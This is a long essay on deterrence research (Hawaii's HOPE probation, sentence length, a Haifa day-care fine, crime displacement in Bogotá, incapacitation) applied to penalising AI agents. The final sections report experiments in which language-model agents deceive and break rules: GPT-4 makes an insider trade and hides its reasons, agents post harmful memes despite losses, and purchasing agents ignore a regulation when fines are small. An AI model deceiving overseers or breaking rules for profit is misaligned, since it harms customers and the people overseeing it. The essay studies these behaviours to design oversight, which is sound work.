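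Hawaii's HOPE programme tried to raise the chances of being caught and of being punished once caught. Judge Steven Alm started it in 2004 for people on probation, who serve their sentence under supervision outside prison. At a warning hearing, a judge tells them that every violation will have consequences. They phone a hotline each weekday to learn whether they must take a drug test that day, and at first they take about six tests a month instead of the usual one. Every detected violation leads to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically to a few days in jail.

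Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, evaluated the programme, partly through a randomised trial. Bulman, in *Hawaii HOPE*, gives the results after one year:

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed probation appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| New arrests | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
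| Days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

HOPE achieved this with less incarceration. Hawken and Kleiman also found that a longer first jail stay did not improve compliance more than a shorter one. But they warned that a less skilfully run version might not work as well, because HOPE needed judges, police, jails and unusually well-trained probation officers to act together at short notice.

By January 2015, 28 US states were already using HOPE or something like it, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that assesses trials of social programmes. Lattimore and colleagues were still testing it in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, where they randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. Across the four sites, HOPE had no significant effect on arrests. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of programme evaluations, rates the programme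 "Ineffective" based on that trial. *Confessions of a Failed “HOPE‐er” (2016)*, a policy essay, reports largely null effects on rearrest at five of six replication sites, including these four.

Poor delivery doesn't obviously explain the difference, since every site met the evaluators' basic standard on at least nine of the 11 programme elements they measured. Interviews in *HOPE is a good thing?* (2021) suggest instead that the programme suited some people, especially those with less entrenched criminal attitudes, better than others.

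Humphreys and Kilmer (2020), in *Still HOPEful*, defend HOPE by arguing that some outcomes varied with how well a site ran the programme. They also point out that the main article left out drug use, a preregistered outcome on which HOPE did significantly better. That result is encouraging, but it comes from drug tests on only 149 people.

HOPE participants also had more recorded violations than the people on ordinary probation. Closer monitoring finds more violations, so they may not have behaved worse. Arrests for new crimes are a better, though imperfect, measure of harm to others. The four-site trial therefore suggests that swift and certain penalties can improve compliance with a closely monitored rule without reducing the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

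### Longer sentences

*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) uses the fact that Florida tries most offenders under 18 in juvenile courts and older ones in adult courts. The expected sentence after an arrest jumps by about 230% on a person's 18th birthday. Age affects crime in many other ways, but few of those effects change overnight, so a sudden drop in offending at 18 would be evidence that the threat of adult punishment deters crime.

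Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 people whom police had first arrested before they turned 17, using exact dates of birth and offence. The odds of a new arrest for a serious crime fell by 1.8% at 18, which was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a fall of 11% or more. Among 10,000 people in this group with no arrest since turning 17, police would arrest about 25 in the week of the 18th birthday, so a 1.8% fall amounts to about half an arrest.

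Perhaps these teenagers didn't know that the law had changed for them. Hjalmarsson (2009) tested this with a national survey of young men. Their average estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts took over. She found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

California's three-strikes law prescribed 25 years to life for any felony committed by someone with two earlier convictions for serious or violent felonies, or "strikes". In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried for two but convicted of only one. The groups were similar in age, race and time served, and which group someone fell into depended partly on luck at trial. Those with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests after release.

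That is a real effect, but it followed an increase in the threatened sentence from about 60 months to at least 260. Economists express such results as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in the penalty. Here it is about −0.06, so doubling the sentence would reduce crime by roughly 6%. Nagin notes that, by Helland and Tabarrok's estimate, the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit of deterring crime.

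Harsher laws may even have increased homicides. Marvell and Moody (2001) found that three-strikes laws in 24 states were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They suggest that some criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid a third conviction. Stigler feared this effect when he objected to severe penalties for lesser offences. However, this is a very large increase to attribute to the few offenders who faced a third strike, and other changes in those states might explain part of it.

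A study in Italy found a larger effect of severity. In 2006 the country released many prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious offence within five years would also serve the rest of the old sentence. Two people could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) found that those with more time left to serve reoffended less. Lee and McCrary put the elasticity at −0.74 after seven months and about −0.45 after a year, several times the Californian figure. These estimates measure the effect of the threat only if people with more time left were otherwise no less likely to reoffend. If that is true, the effect may have been larger because the threat was personal and easy to understand.

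A penalty also has to be somewhat severe to deter people. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski (2008) ran a randomised trial with people who owed court fines and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin reconciles this with the other results by proposing that severity has diminishing returns, so that going from no jail to a few days in jail deters many people, but adding ten years to a twenty-year sentence deters very few.

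How much better certainty works than severity is harder to estimate, because the studies don't measure the two in comparable units. Doubling patrols reduced crime calls by 6% to 13%, which is not far from the 6% reduction that the Californian elasticity implies for doubling a sentence. But doubling patrols doesn't double the chance of arrest, and the trial didn't measure how much that chance rose. The case for certainty depends more on how consistently it works and on the cost of long prison terms. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that moving money from prisons to police could probably reduce crime at no extra cost.

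### Why the chance of being caught may matter more

Offenders may discount the future heavily, so the later years of a long sentence seem almost irrelevant to them. Suppose someone counts each year in prison as half as bad as the year before it. Two years then feel like 1.5 first years (1 + 0.5), and ten years feel like 2.0. Making the sentence five times as long makes it feel only a third worse, whereas doubling the chance of being caught doubles the expected punishment. For a patient person who discounts by only 5% a year, the same increase in the sentence takes it from 1.95 first years to 8.0. Lee and McCrary found that such patience fits their Florida data poorly, and that offenders seem to have much shorter time horizons. Hawken and Kleiman likewise argue that crime attracts impulsive people, who respond more to small, immediate penalties than to large, distant ones.

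The risk of being caught may also deter people more than the severity of the punishment because they notice it more. Someone deciding whether to break a window can see a patrol car but may never have read the statute that sets the maximum sentence for burglary. To make the penalties known, Boston's Operation Ceasefire called gang members to meetings and told them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang. Evaluations of similar programmes in other cities have had varied results, and researchers have scaled back some early claims of very large effects.

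People also respond only to the risk they perceive. NIJ advises that even very harsh punishment won't deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught. However, people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, explains that when the perceived risk is very low, a small increase in it can change behaviour a lot. This might explain why a modest increase in patrols has a noticeable effect.

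Finally, people who are arrested can lose their job, their standing and the respect of their family, whatever sentence they receive. Nagin suggests that these losses may far exceed the official penalty. The losses depend mostly on being caught, so a longer sentence adds little to them.

### A fine that increased late pick-ups

Certain detection doesn't guarantee that a penalty will work. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The centres already recorded late parents by name, so the parents knew that nobody would overlook them. The fine stayed in force for twelve weeks. Averaged over the centres,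 the number of late pick-ups per week was:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not fall in the four weeks after the fine ended. This harmed the teachers, who had to stay late about twice as often and received none of the money. The fines went to the centres' owners, who would have collected about 980 shekels a week in total if each late pick-up brought one fine.

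Gneezy and Rustichini explain the result by what parents learned from the fine. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents might have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel their child. Once there was a fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. A related explanation is that the fine turned lateness from an imposition on the teacher into a service parents could buy. The fine was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

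Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness, and they don't claim that fines generally backfire. Their sample was small, and the published article leaves out two centres because their records were incomplete. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), a draft of *A Fine is a Price*, includes one of these, a seventh centre with the fine, where late pick-ups stayed at about six a week. Including it lowers the average during the fine from 16.4 to 14.9 late pick-ups per centre per week, which is still nearly double the starting level.

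*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the opposite result at 32 municipal after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced fines. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child in extreme cases. Parents therefore had no reason to think a small payment was the worst that could happen. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

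In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in online surveys. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, but they might behave differently with a real teacher waiting.

### Human traits behind these results

Many of these penalties rely on people remembering them. In the Hawaiian pilot, about a third of the people who broke a rule once did not do so again during their first year, and the proportion was similar after a second or third violation. A language model with no record of its last suspension can't learn from it in this way. Even for people, remembering a punishment is not always enough to prevent reoffending. Nagin and his co-authors found that imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it, compared with penalties served outside prison. About half of the people who leave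 US prisons are back inside within three years, according to Doleac's *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*.

Fear and impatience also shape the results. A few days in jail worked in Hawaii because people disliked jail, and long sentences did little in Florida, perhaps because teenagers barely thought about the later years. An agent that multiplied the probability of a penalty by its size would respond equally to certainty and severity, and one that gave penalties no weight would respond to neither. Experiments on agents should therefore vary certainty and severity separately instead of assuming that agents respond as people do.

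Much of the deterrent effect of an arrest comes from the damage to a person's reputation, which lasts because people keep the same name, family and employer afterwards. An AI agent has a comparable reputation to lose only while its operator keeps it under one identity.

A person also has only one body, so an officer on a street corner can watch a potential robber and a jail can hold them. But an operator can run the same model as a thousand agents in different markets at once, so suspending one leaves 999 still trading.

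## Field studies of people: displacement and incapacitation

When police watch one street, a thief can move to the next, and someone else can take a drug seller's place after a court jails the seller. Some field studies have tried to find out where crime goes after enforcement and how much of it stops while offenders are in jail.

### Ways for crime to move

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for police, uses a burglary example to show what to look for after a preventive measure. If a city gates the alleys behind a row of houses to stop burglars from breaking in through the back, they may come in through the front (a change of method), break into businesses (a change of target), or start robbing people nearby (a change of offence). They may also move to another district or come at a different hour. If they give up, new burglars may replace them.

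The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* points out that offenders can also wait for a police crackdown to end, since crackdowns are temporary by definition. Waiting doesn't help offenders if the obstacle is permanent, such as a gate.

The benefits can also spread to alleys without gates, which is called diffusion. Burglars who hear about the gates may not know which alleys have them, and so avoid the whole neighbourhood.

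To measure either effect, researchers draw a buffer zone around the treated area, where displaced crime would probably go, and use a similar but distant area for comparison. In this invented example, burglary was falling by 10% everywhere for unrelated reasons:

| | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected without gates | Effect of gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated streets | 100 | 70 | 90 | −20 |
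| Buffer zone | 100 | 110 | 90 | +20 |
| Distant area | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The gates moved 20 burglaries into the buffer zone and prevented none. A researcher who ignored the buffer zone would conclude that the gates prevented 20. Burglary fell by 30 on the gated streets and rose by 10 in the buffer zone, so a researcher who used the buffer zone as the comparison group would conclude that they prevented 40.

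### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of movement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

| What might change | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
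|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere. In the 13 studies where the reviewers could compare displaced crime with the gains, the gains were larger on average. The Center advises using the figures only as a general guide, because the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

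Studies can also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to a district that shares no data or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. Nearly half of the checks looked for a change of place, while only 31 looked for a change of time, even though that form turned up most often. Most situational measures are closer to prevention than to penalties, so the review can't show how often fines displace crime.

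Weisburd and colleagues (2006) designed a study to look for displacement. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, cracked down on a street drug market and a street prostitution market, and observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to these sites and the surrounding blocks. Crime didn't move to the surrounding blocks, which improved too, although they had received no extra policing.

One likely reason is that moving is hard for people who depend on a particular place. The Center notes that competing sellers often control other drug markets and keep outsiders away. Offenders also tend to stick to places, targets and methods they know. After a similar crackdown in London, researchers found that many of the women had sold sex only because it was an easy way to make money, and stopped when it became riskier and took more effort.

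### Property crime and violent crime in Bogotá

In 2016 Bogotá ran a much larger test. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets (each the stretch between two intersections) to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. The city hired no extra officers. Existing patrols spent about 77 more minutes a day than the usual 92 on 756 of the streets.

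The researchers also had crime reports for 77,848 other streets within 250 metres of the experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) estimate that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets but increased reported crime in the city by about 800, or 2%. That implies roughly 900 more crimes nearby, or about one for every 85 streets over eight months. A small study would probably have missed an increase spread over so many streets. The citywide increase isn't statistically significant, so the measures may not have raised crime, but the published article rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

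Property crime rose by an estimated 990 crimes, while violent crime fell by an estimated 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief deterred on one street still needs money and can steal elsewhere, whereas someone deterred from attacking a person in a moment of anger may never attack anyone. As other examples of persistent motives, they cite drunk drivers in India, who took other routes to avoid police checkpoints, and drug traffickers in Mexico, who moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

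If these estimates are right, Bogotá had more crime but possibly less harm, since 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults could easily outweigh 990 more property crimes. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle this.

The Bogotá results are hard to reconcile with the more optimistic reviews. This may be partly because earlier studies were too small. The median study of hot-spot policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some studies looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. Displacement may also depend on the city and on what its offenders want. It is probably a greater concern when penalising commercial deception than when penalising bar fights, because the deceiver's motive persists.

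### Protection that thieves can see

A steering lock protects the car it is on, but a thief can see it and take the next car instead. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car so that police can trace it after a theft. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so it makes every car in the area riskier to steal, and they are no less likely to choose a car that has it than one that doesn't.

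Ayres and Levitt (1998) found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available. Car thieves could have switched to burglary, but the study found that other crime didn't change appreciably. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after the device arrived. These are total declines, so other causes may account for part of them.

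Ayres and Levitt estimate that the benefit to society of an additional LoJack was historically fifteen times its cost. Most of that benefit goes to other car owners, so people have too little reason to buy one. The benefit also depends on thieves not knowing which cars have the device. If they learned that only one model carried it, they could avoid that model and steal other cars instead, as they can when they see a steering lock.

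### Locking up offenders

To measure incapacitation, researchers have to work out how much crime a prisoner would have committed if free.

In August 2006 Italy released a third of its prisoners at once. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova used this release to study the threat of unfinished sentences, and Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, used it to measure incapacitation in three ways. They tested whether national crime jumped when the prisoners came out, whether it fell as the prison population grew back, and whether changes in crime followed the pardoned prisoners to their home provinces. All three tests pointed to a substantial effect. A slow trend in crime wouldn't explain a sudden jump, and a national recession wouldn't explain why changes in crime matched where the former prisoners lived. The true effect may be larger, because the threat of serving the rest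 of their old sentences gave these people an unusual reason to avoid crime.

A 2001 Dutch law let courts give prolific offenders prison terms about ten times longer than usual. Vollaard (2013), in *Preventing crime through selective incapacitation*, compared 31 cities that applied the law to different degrees and found that it reduced theft by 25%. Yet DutchNews.nl's *Long sentences save society millions* (2010) reported that the special prison unit held only about 500 people, mostly drug addicts who stole to pay for their habit. Some of the fall in theft may have come from deterrence, though addicts seem unlikely to respond much to a distant threat. Vollaard told DutchNews.nl that longer sentences for everyone else "cost money and deliver little".

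Other Dutch research supports that contrast. *The Incapacitation Effect of First-Time Imprisonment* (2013) estimates that a year in prison for a first-time prisoner prevents only 2.0 to 2.5 offences that the police would have recorded.

### Diminishing returns

Vollaard also found that the law prevented less crime per prisoner as cities used it more. To see why, suppose that out of 100 thieves, five steal 100 times a year each, 20 steal ten times, and 75 steal once, and that no one replaces those who are jailed. Jailing the top five for a year prevents 500 thefts, or 100 per prisoner. Jailing the next 20 prevents ten per prisoner, and jailing the rest prevents one per prisoner, so jailing all 95 prevents only 275 thefts.

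That assumes the court knows which five to choose. If it picked five at random, it would prevent only about 39 thefts on average. Criminologists disagree about how well courts can pick the right people. Shawn Bushway, as described in a City Journal opinion piece, accepts that a few people commit a disproportionate share of crime but doubts that anyone can identify them reliably. The piece replies that longer sentences for repeat offenders are a well-established solution. The Dutch theft figures support that reply for offenders with very long records. But *Selectively Incapacitating Frequent Offenders*, a simulation study by Nieuwbeerta and a colleague, found that the prison places needed for selective policies typically cost more than the policies saved by reducing crime.

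### Does prison only postpone crime?

Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies and obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight. He found significant problems with the methods of seven and substantially reinterpreted four. His best estimate is that, at typical US margins, jailing fewer people would have no net effect on crime outside prison, though he calls this uncertain.

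Roodman accepts that prison incapacitates people, but he argues in *Aftereffects* (2017) that longer stays in US prisons typically lead to more crime after release. If an extra year in prison prevents seven crimes but leads the prisoner to commit seven more later, it has only postponed the harm.

*Prison And Crime* (Alexander, 2024) estimates that a year of imprisonment prevents about six property crimes and one violent crime, with smaller benefits in countries that already imprison more people. Alexander agrees with Roodman that longer sentences deter very little, but thinks most evidence shows only modest aftereffects from longer sentences and possibly significant ones from short stays. *Response to Scott Alexander on Imprisonment* is more sceptical of Roodman. It starts from the presumption that longer imprisonment reduces crime, unless strong evidence shows that prisons make people so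 much worse that this outweighs everything else.

Nagin and his co-authors found that prison leaves later offending unchanged or slightly higher, which fits Alexander's view better. But they compared prison with other punishments, whereas Roodman's claim is mainly about longer versus shorter stays. Neither total includes crimes inside prison, where the victims are often other prisoners, so some of the harm that incapacitation appears to prevent still happens but isn't counted.

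### Vacancies

Jailing a burglar probably makes some houses safer, because his absence doesn't create an opening for another burglar. A jailed drug seller leaves behind customers who still want to buy, and whoever serves them next gets the income. If a replacement arrives within a week, a two-year sentence prevents a week of sales. Jailing the seller may even draw in someone who would never have sold drugs otherwise. In that case, counting the crimes the jailed seller would have committed greatly overstates the benefit of jailing him.

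The Jersey City results don't contradict this, because the crackdown there made the site worse for every seller and buyer, whereas an arrest removes one seller and leaves the site profitable.

### Agents that an operator can copy or relaunch

In these studies, removing offenders reduces harm most when a few of them cause most of the harm, nobody replaces them, and they can't easily find other targets. Whether software meets these conditions depends largely on what the penalty removes.

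Suppose 1,000 trading agents each deceive one customer a week, at a cost of 150 per customer. Suspending ten agents saves customers only 1,500 of the 150,000 they lose each week. But if a single operator runs 900 of the agents, barring that operator saves 135,000. Harm from software can be highly concentrated, even when every agent does equally little, if the agents share an owner, a set of instructions or a model. An exchange that ranks individual agents by their violations would miss this concentration.

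Replacement is an even bigger problem with AI agents than in a drug market. A new seller has to learn the trade and win over customers, but a copy of a suspended agent has the same abilities from the start. The operator also keeps the profit motive that led to the violation. Suspension therefore incapacitates an agent only if the operator needs something scarce to replace it, such as a verified identity, a licence or a large deposit. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop every copy at once by withdrawing it, whereas prison can't remove every offender of a given type. Withdrawal would also stop all the honest agents using the model, and it can't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

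Human thieves tend to stay near places they know, partly because learning a new area takes time. A general-purpose agent can read another exchange's rules in seconds, so unfamiliarity gives little protection. If it is told to maximise profit, its motive is also as persistent as a Bogotá thief's. Limited access can still keep it from moving, because an agent with a key to only one exchange can't trade on another until somebody gives it a second key. Some violations may be more like crimes of passion, such as when an agent quotes a false price only because a customer phrased a question oddly. Blocking that message may be enough, because the agent has no continuing reason to deceive anyone.

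Exchanges could also follow LoJack's example by auditing random trades without revealing in advance which ones. Agents or operators who respond to risk would then have reason to be honest in every trade. If only one exchange did this and everyone knew which, it would protect its own customers, possibly at the expense of other exchanges' customers.

Roodman's worry about aftereffects mostly does not apply to an agent with fixed weights and no memory, because the agent comes back from a suspension no worse than before.

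## Experiments that vary the penalty for one language-model agent

The most direct way to test whether a language model responds to a penalty is to give it a chance to break a rule, change the penalty and count the violations. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran an early experiment of this general kind, putting GPT-4 in charge of a simulated trading account. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then hid its reasons. Strong prohibitions reduced the deception but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4 is long out of date. The trade was the financially tempting choice, so the test provides little evidence about misbehaviour that loses money.

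### A market where harmful posts lose money

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulates Reddit, a site where users vote on posts and authors collect the votes as "karma". In each round an agent reads about a real viral event, then picks a meme and a community to post it in. Some of the memes are harmful because they contain slurs, mock people's disability or ethnicity, present invented claims about a public figure as fact, or advocate harm as a joke. The agent normally has to grow its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. The ten models were GPT-5.1, two versions of Gemini 3, two Mistral models, three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma3.

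A post earns 6 × b × f karma, where b is the meme's basic popularity, from 0 to 1,000, and f is how well the community suits it, from 0.15 to 1. A harmful post also has a 30% chance of removal, in which case it earns nothing and the agent loses 4b. In the best community, where f is 1, the expected payoffs are

harmful post: 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

harmless post: 6b

Harmful memes were slightly more popular, with an average b of 850 against 757 for funny harmless ones, but this didn't make up for the removals. Sakib and colleagues calculated the payoff of the best harmful and the best harmless meme in each of 98 events:

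| Chance of removal | Harmful post, per b | Best harmful meme, average | Best harmless meme, average | Events where the harmful meme earns less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5b | 4,756 | 5,425 | 70 |
| 20% | 4b | 3,805 | 5,425 | 98 |
| 30% | 3b | 2,854 | 5,425 | 98 |
| 50% | b | 951 | 5,425 | 98 |

Misbehaviour was therefore unprofitable but still common. The share of harmful choices ranged from 26% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for the smaller Gemma model. In a tournament between the ten models, nine would have finished with more karma if each of their harmful posts had earned as much as the same model's average funny, harmless post.

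These counts overstate the harm. When Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 "harmful" choices by hand, they judged 152 to be harmful and the other 228 to be merely edgy. The simulation also has no readers, so it can't measure how much damage a post does.

### Raising the chance of removal

Sakib and colleagues then raised the disclosed chance of removal from 30% to 50%. They kept the deduction for each removal at 4b, so this tests the effect of the penalty's certainty with its severity held fixed.

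| | Harmful choices at 30% | Harmful choices at 50% | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 30.3% | 36.4% | +6.1 (−3.0 to +15.2) |
| Instructions with financial pressure | 40.4% | 42.6% | +2.2 (−3.1 to +5.1) |

The expected payoff of a harmful post fell by two-thirds, from 3b to b, but agents chose harmful posts more often in both conditions. Both intervals include zero, so the increases may be due to chance, but a fall of much more than three points is unlikely in either condition.

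The extra removals could still have reduced harm by taking posts down, though not through deterrence. With a 30% chance of removal, 100 neutral choices would leave about 21 harmful posts online, compared with 18 at a 50% chance. Under pressure, the figures would be 28 and 21. This is the most favourable reading, because a real post does some of its damage before a moderator removes it.

A separate test with four models lowered the chance of removal to 20%. Without pressure, harmful choices stayed within three points of their earlier level. Under pressure, they rose by 8 to 17 points, which suggests that pressured agents respond somewhat to the likelihood of removal. Yet raising the chance from 30% to 50% had no visible effect on them. Agents may treat any risk above some level as equally serious, or random variation may explain part of the difference between the two tests. MemeEconomy did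 not vary the size of the deduction, so it provides no evidence about severity.

### What the agents knew about their payoffs

The agents didn't see the payoff formula. Their instructions warned that "edgy or offensive memes have a 30% removal chance" and that removal would reduce their karma, but didn't give the size of the deduction or the popularity of each meme. Elsewhere the paper quotes a vaguer warning with no percentage, so some runs may not have included the number. The harmful memes weren't labelled either, but this was probably a minor obstacle, because models classified 81 of 92 such memes as harmful when Sakib and colleagues showed them the memes outside the market.

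An agent might therefore have chosen harmful memes because it overestimated their popularity. Suppose an agent believes that an offensive meme is k times as popular as a harmless one. If it guesses the deduction correctly, the offensive meme looks more profitable when k × (6 − 10p) is greater than 6, where p is the chance of removal. If it assumes that removal costs only the post's own earnings, k only needs to exceed 1/(1 − p).

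| Chance of removal | k needed if the agent guesses the deduction correctly | k needed if it expects no deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 |

An agent would still post offensive memes at 50% if it thought they were three times as popular and the deduction was trivial. It would be acting on its own estimate of the payoffs, just as people respond to the risk they perceive. Sakib and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Their results show that making misbehaviour unprofitable isn't enough to stop it, but they don't show that agents would ignore a loss they could see. Running the same test with the formula in the instructions would help to show whether agents misjudge the payoffs or ignore the loss.

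### Choices after a removal

In the tournament, agents made harmful choices 63.3% of the time in the round after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a clean round. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal doesn't deter harmful choices, and at one point they say penalties triggered an escalation.

The comparison can't show that punishment backfires, because it mixes models that chose harmful memes at very different rates. The larger Gemma model chose them in 92% of rounds and the largest Qwen model in 22%. Models that post more harmful memes also tend to have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal.

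By a rough calculation, differences between models might explain 5 to 16 points of the 29-point gap. Suppose each model made harmful choices at its own tournament rate, regardless of earlier removals, and lost 30% of its harmful posts to removal. Harmful choices would then make up about 60% of rounds after a removal and 44% of rounds after a clean one. With the paper's reported removal rates, which seem to include posts removed for other reasons, the figures would be about 50% and 45%. The published rates aren't fully consistent with one another, so the rest of the 29-point gap may not mean much.

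The simulation offers a better comparison because it removes harmful posts at random, so some agents lose a harmful post while others keep theirs. If, within the same model, the agents that lost a post made fewer harmful choices in the next round than those that kept one, that would be evidence of deterrence.

### A rule that eliminated low earners

In the pressured version of the game, the target was raised to 50,000 karma, and agents were told they would be eliminated if their balance fell to 10,000. They were also told that they were on a losing streak because they had played cautiously. All ten models made more harmful choices under this pressure, by 14.8 points on average. But blaming the losses on caution comes close to recommending risk, so the effect of that message needs to be separated from the effects of the higher target and the threat of elimination.

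Sakib and colleagues tested the parts separately with three models, using the same 33 events and the same random removals each time:

| What they added | Change in harmful choices, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An order to maximise karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| A higher target, without elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
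| The elimination rule, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive wording, with elimination already in place | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect when added on its own. It severely penalised agents for low earnings, not for misconduct. MemeEconomy didn't test a rule that eliminated agents for posting harmful memes, which might have had the opposite effect.

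An agent that knew the payoffs would have responded to the threat by avoiding harmful memes, because they made elimination more likely. Harmful posts offered too little extra karma to be a sensible gamble, even for an agent that needed a big win. In the best community, an average harmful post earned about 5,100 karma if it survived and lost 3,400 if it didn't, while an average funny harmless post earned about 4,540. The higher target was also within reach, since Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the ordinary version with about 74,000 karma.

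An operator could create the same conflict by accident if it forbids deception but shuts down its least profitable trading agents. If the agents know this, the threat of shutdown may undermine the ban.

In another variation, the model advised a client instead of investing for itself. Harmful recommendations were on average 9.1 percentage points more common than harmful choices had been, mostly because Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 27% to 49%. The other two models' rates rose by about three points each. The test is small, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to be more careful when someone else, usually the operator, bears the loss.

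### Simulated citizens who obey

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found a much stronger response to punishment. They generated 10,000 fictional people whose age, income, education and other traits followed national statistics. A language model decided what each person would do when tempted to shoplift, attack someone in a bar or take part in the sex trade. Each scenario offered two legal options and one that was a crime in at least some of the countries studied.

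The prompt described punishment at one of six levels, from almost no consequences to years in prison. In the main results, for Qwen2.5-72B and one developed country, crime rose sharply when the prompt said people rarely got into trouble, and fell as the described punishment grew harsher. By the fourth level, "serious consequences likely", crime was zero for all three offences.

That phrase covers both certainty and severity, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The model was also playing a person, and its answers may reflect common beliefs about how people respond to punishment. Real offenders respond much less. Teenagers in Florida barely changed their behaviour when they became liable to adult sentences. It is therefore hard to believe that nobody would steal in a population of 10,000 that included drug users and people exposed to gangs.

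Wang and colleagues defend the simulation by comparing it with official statistics. With no information about punishment, Qwen's theft rate was 1.16%, close to the country's real figure of 1.35%. But the simulated rate is the share of people who steal in one tempting situation, while the official rate is recorded thefts per head of population, so the match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic. The other main model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an assault rate of 12%, compared with a real figure of 0.26%.

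Wang and colleagues also simulated a company that tried to maximise its profit at the expense of three workers. When new laws closed one loophole, for instance by raising fines, the company found another way to exploit the workers, which is displacement to a new method. The workers still did better on average under the evolving laws than with no law, scoring 67.5 against 58.8 on a measure that combined pay, hours and safety. Harm may therefore have fallen despite the displacement, but the researchers ran each version only six times and the scores varied widely.

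### A small fine can be worse than none

Okamoto and colleagues tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant that was told to be cost-conscious. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Obeying the rule therefore cost at least $2,400. The instructions either mentioned no fine or gave its size and a rough likelihood of being caught. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of choices that complied was:

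| How the instructions described the rule | No fine mentioned | $2,400, "unlikely" | $4,800, "possible" | $7,200, "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a requirement | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| As a regulation that exists | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
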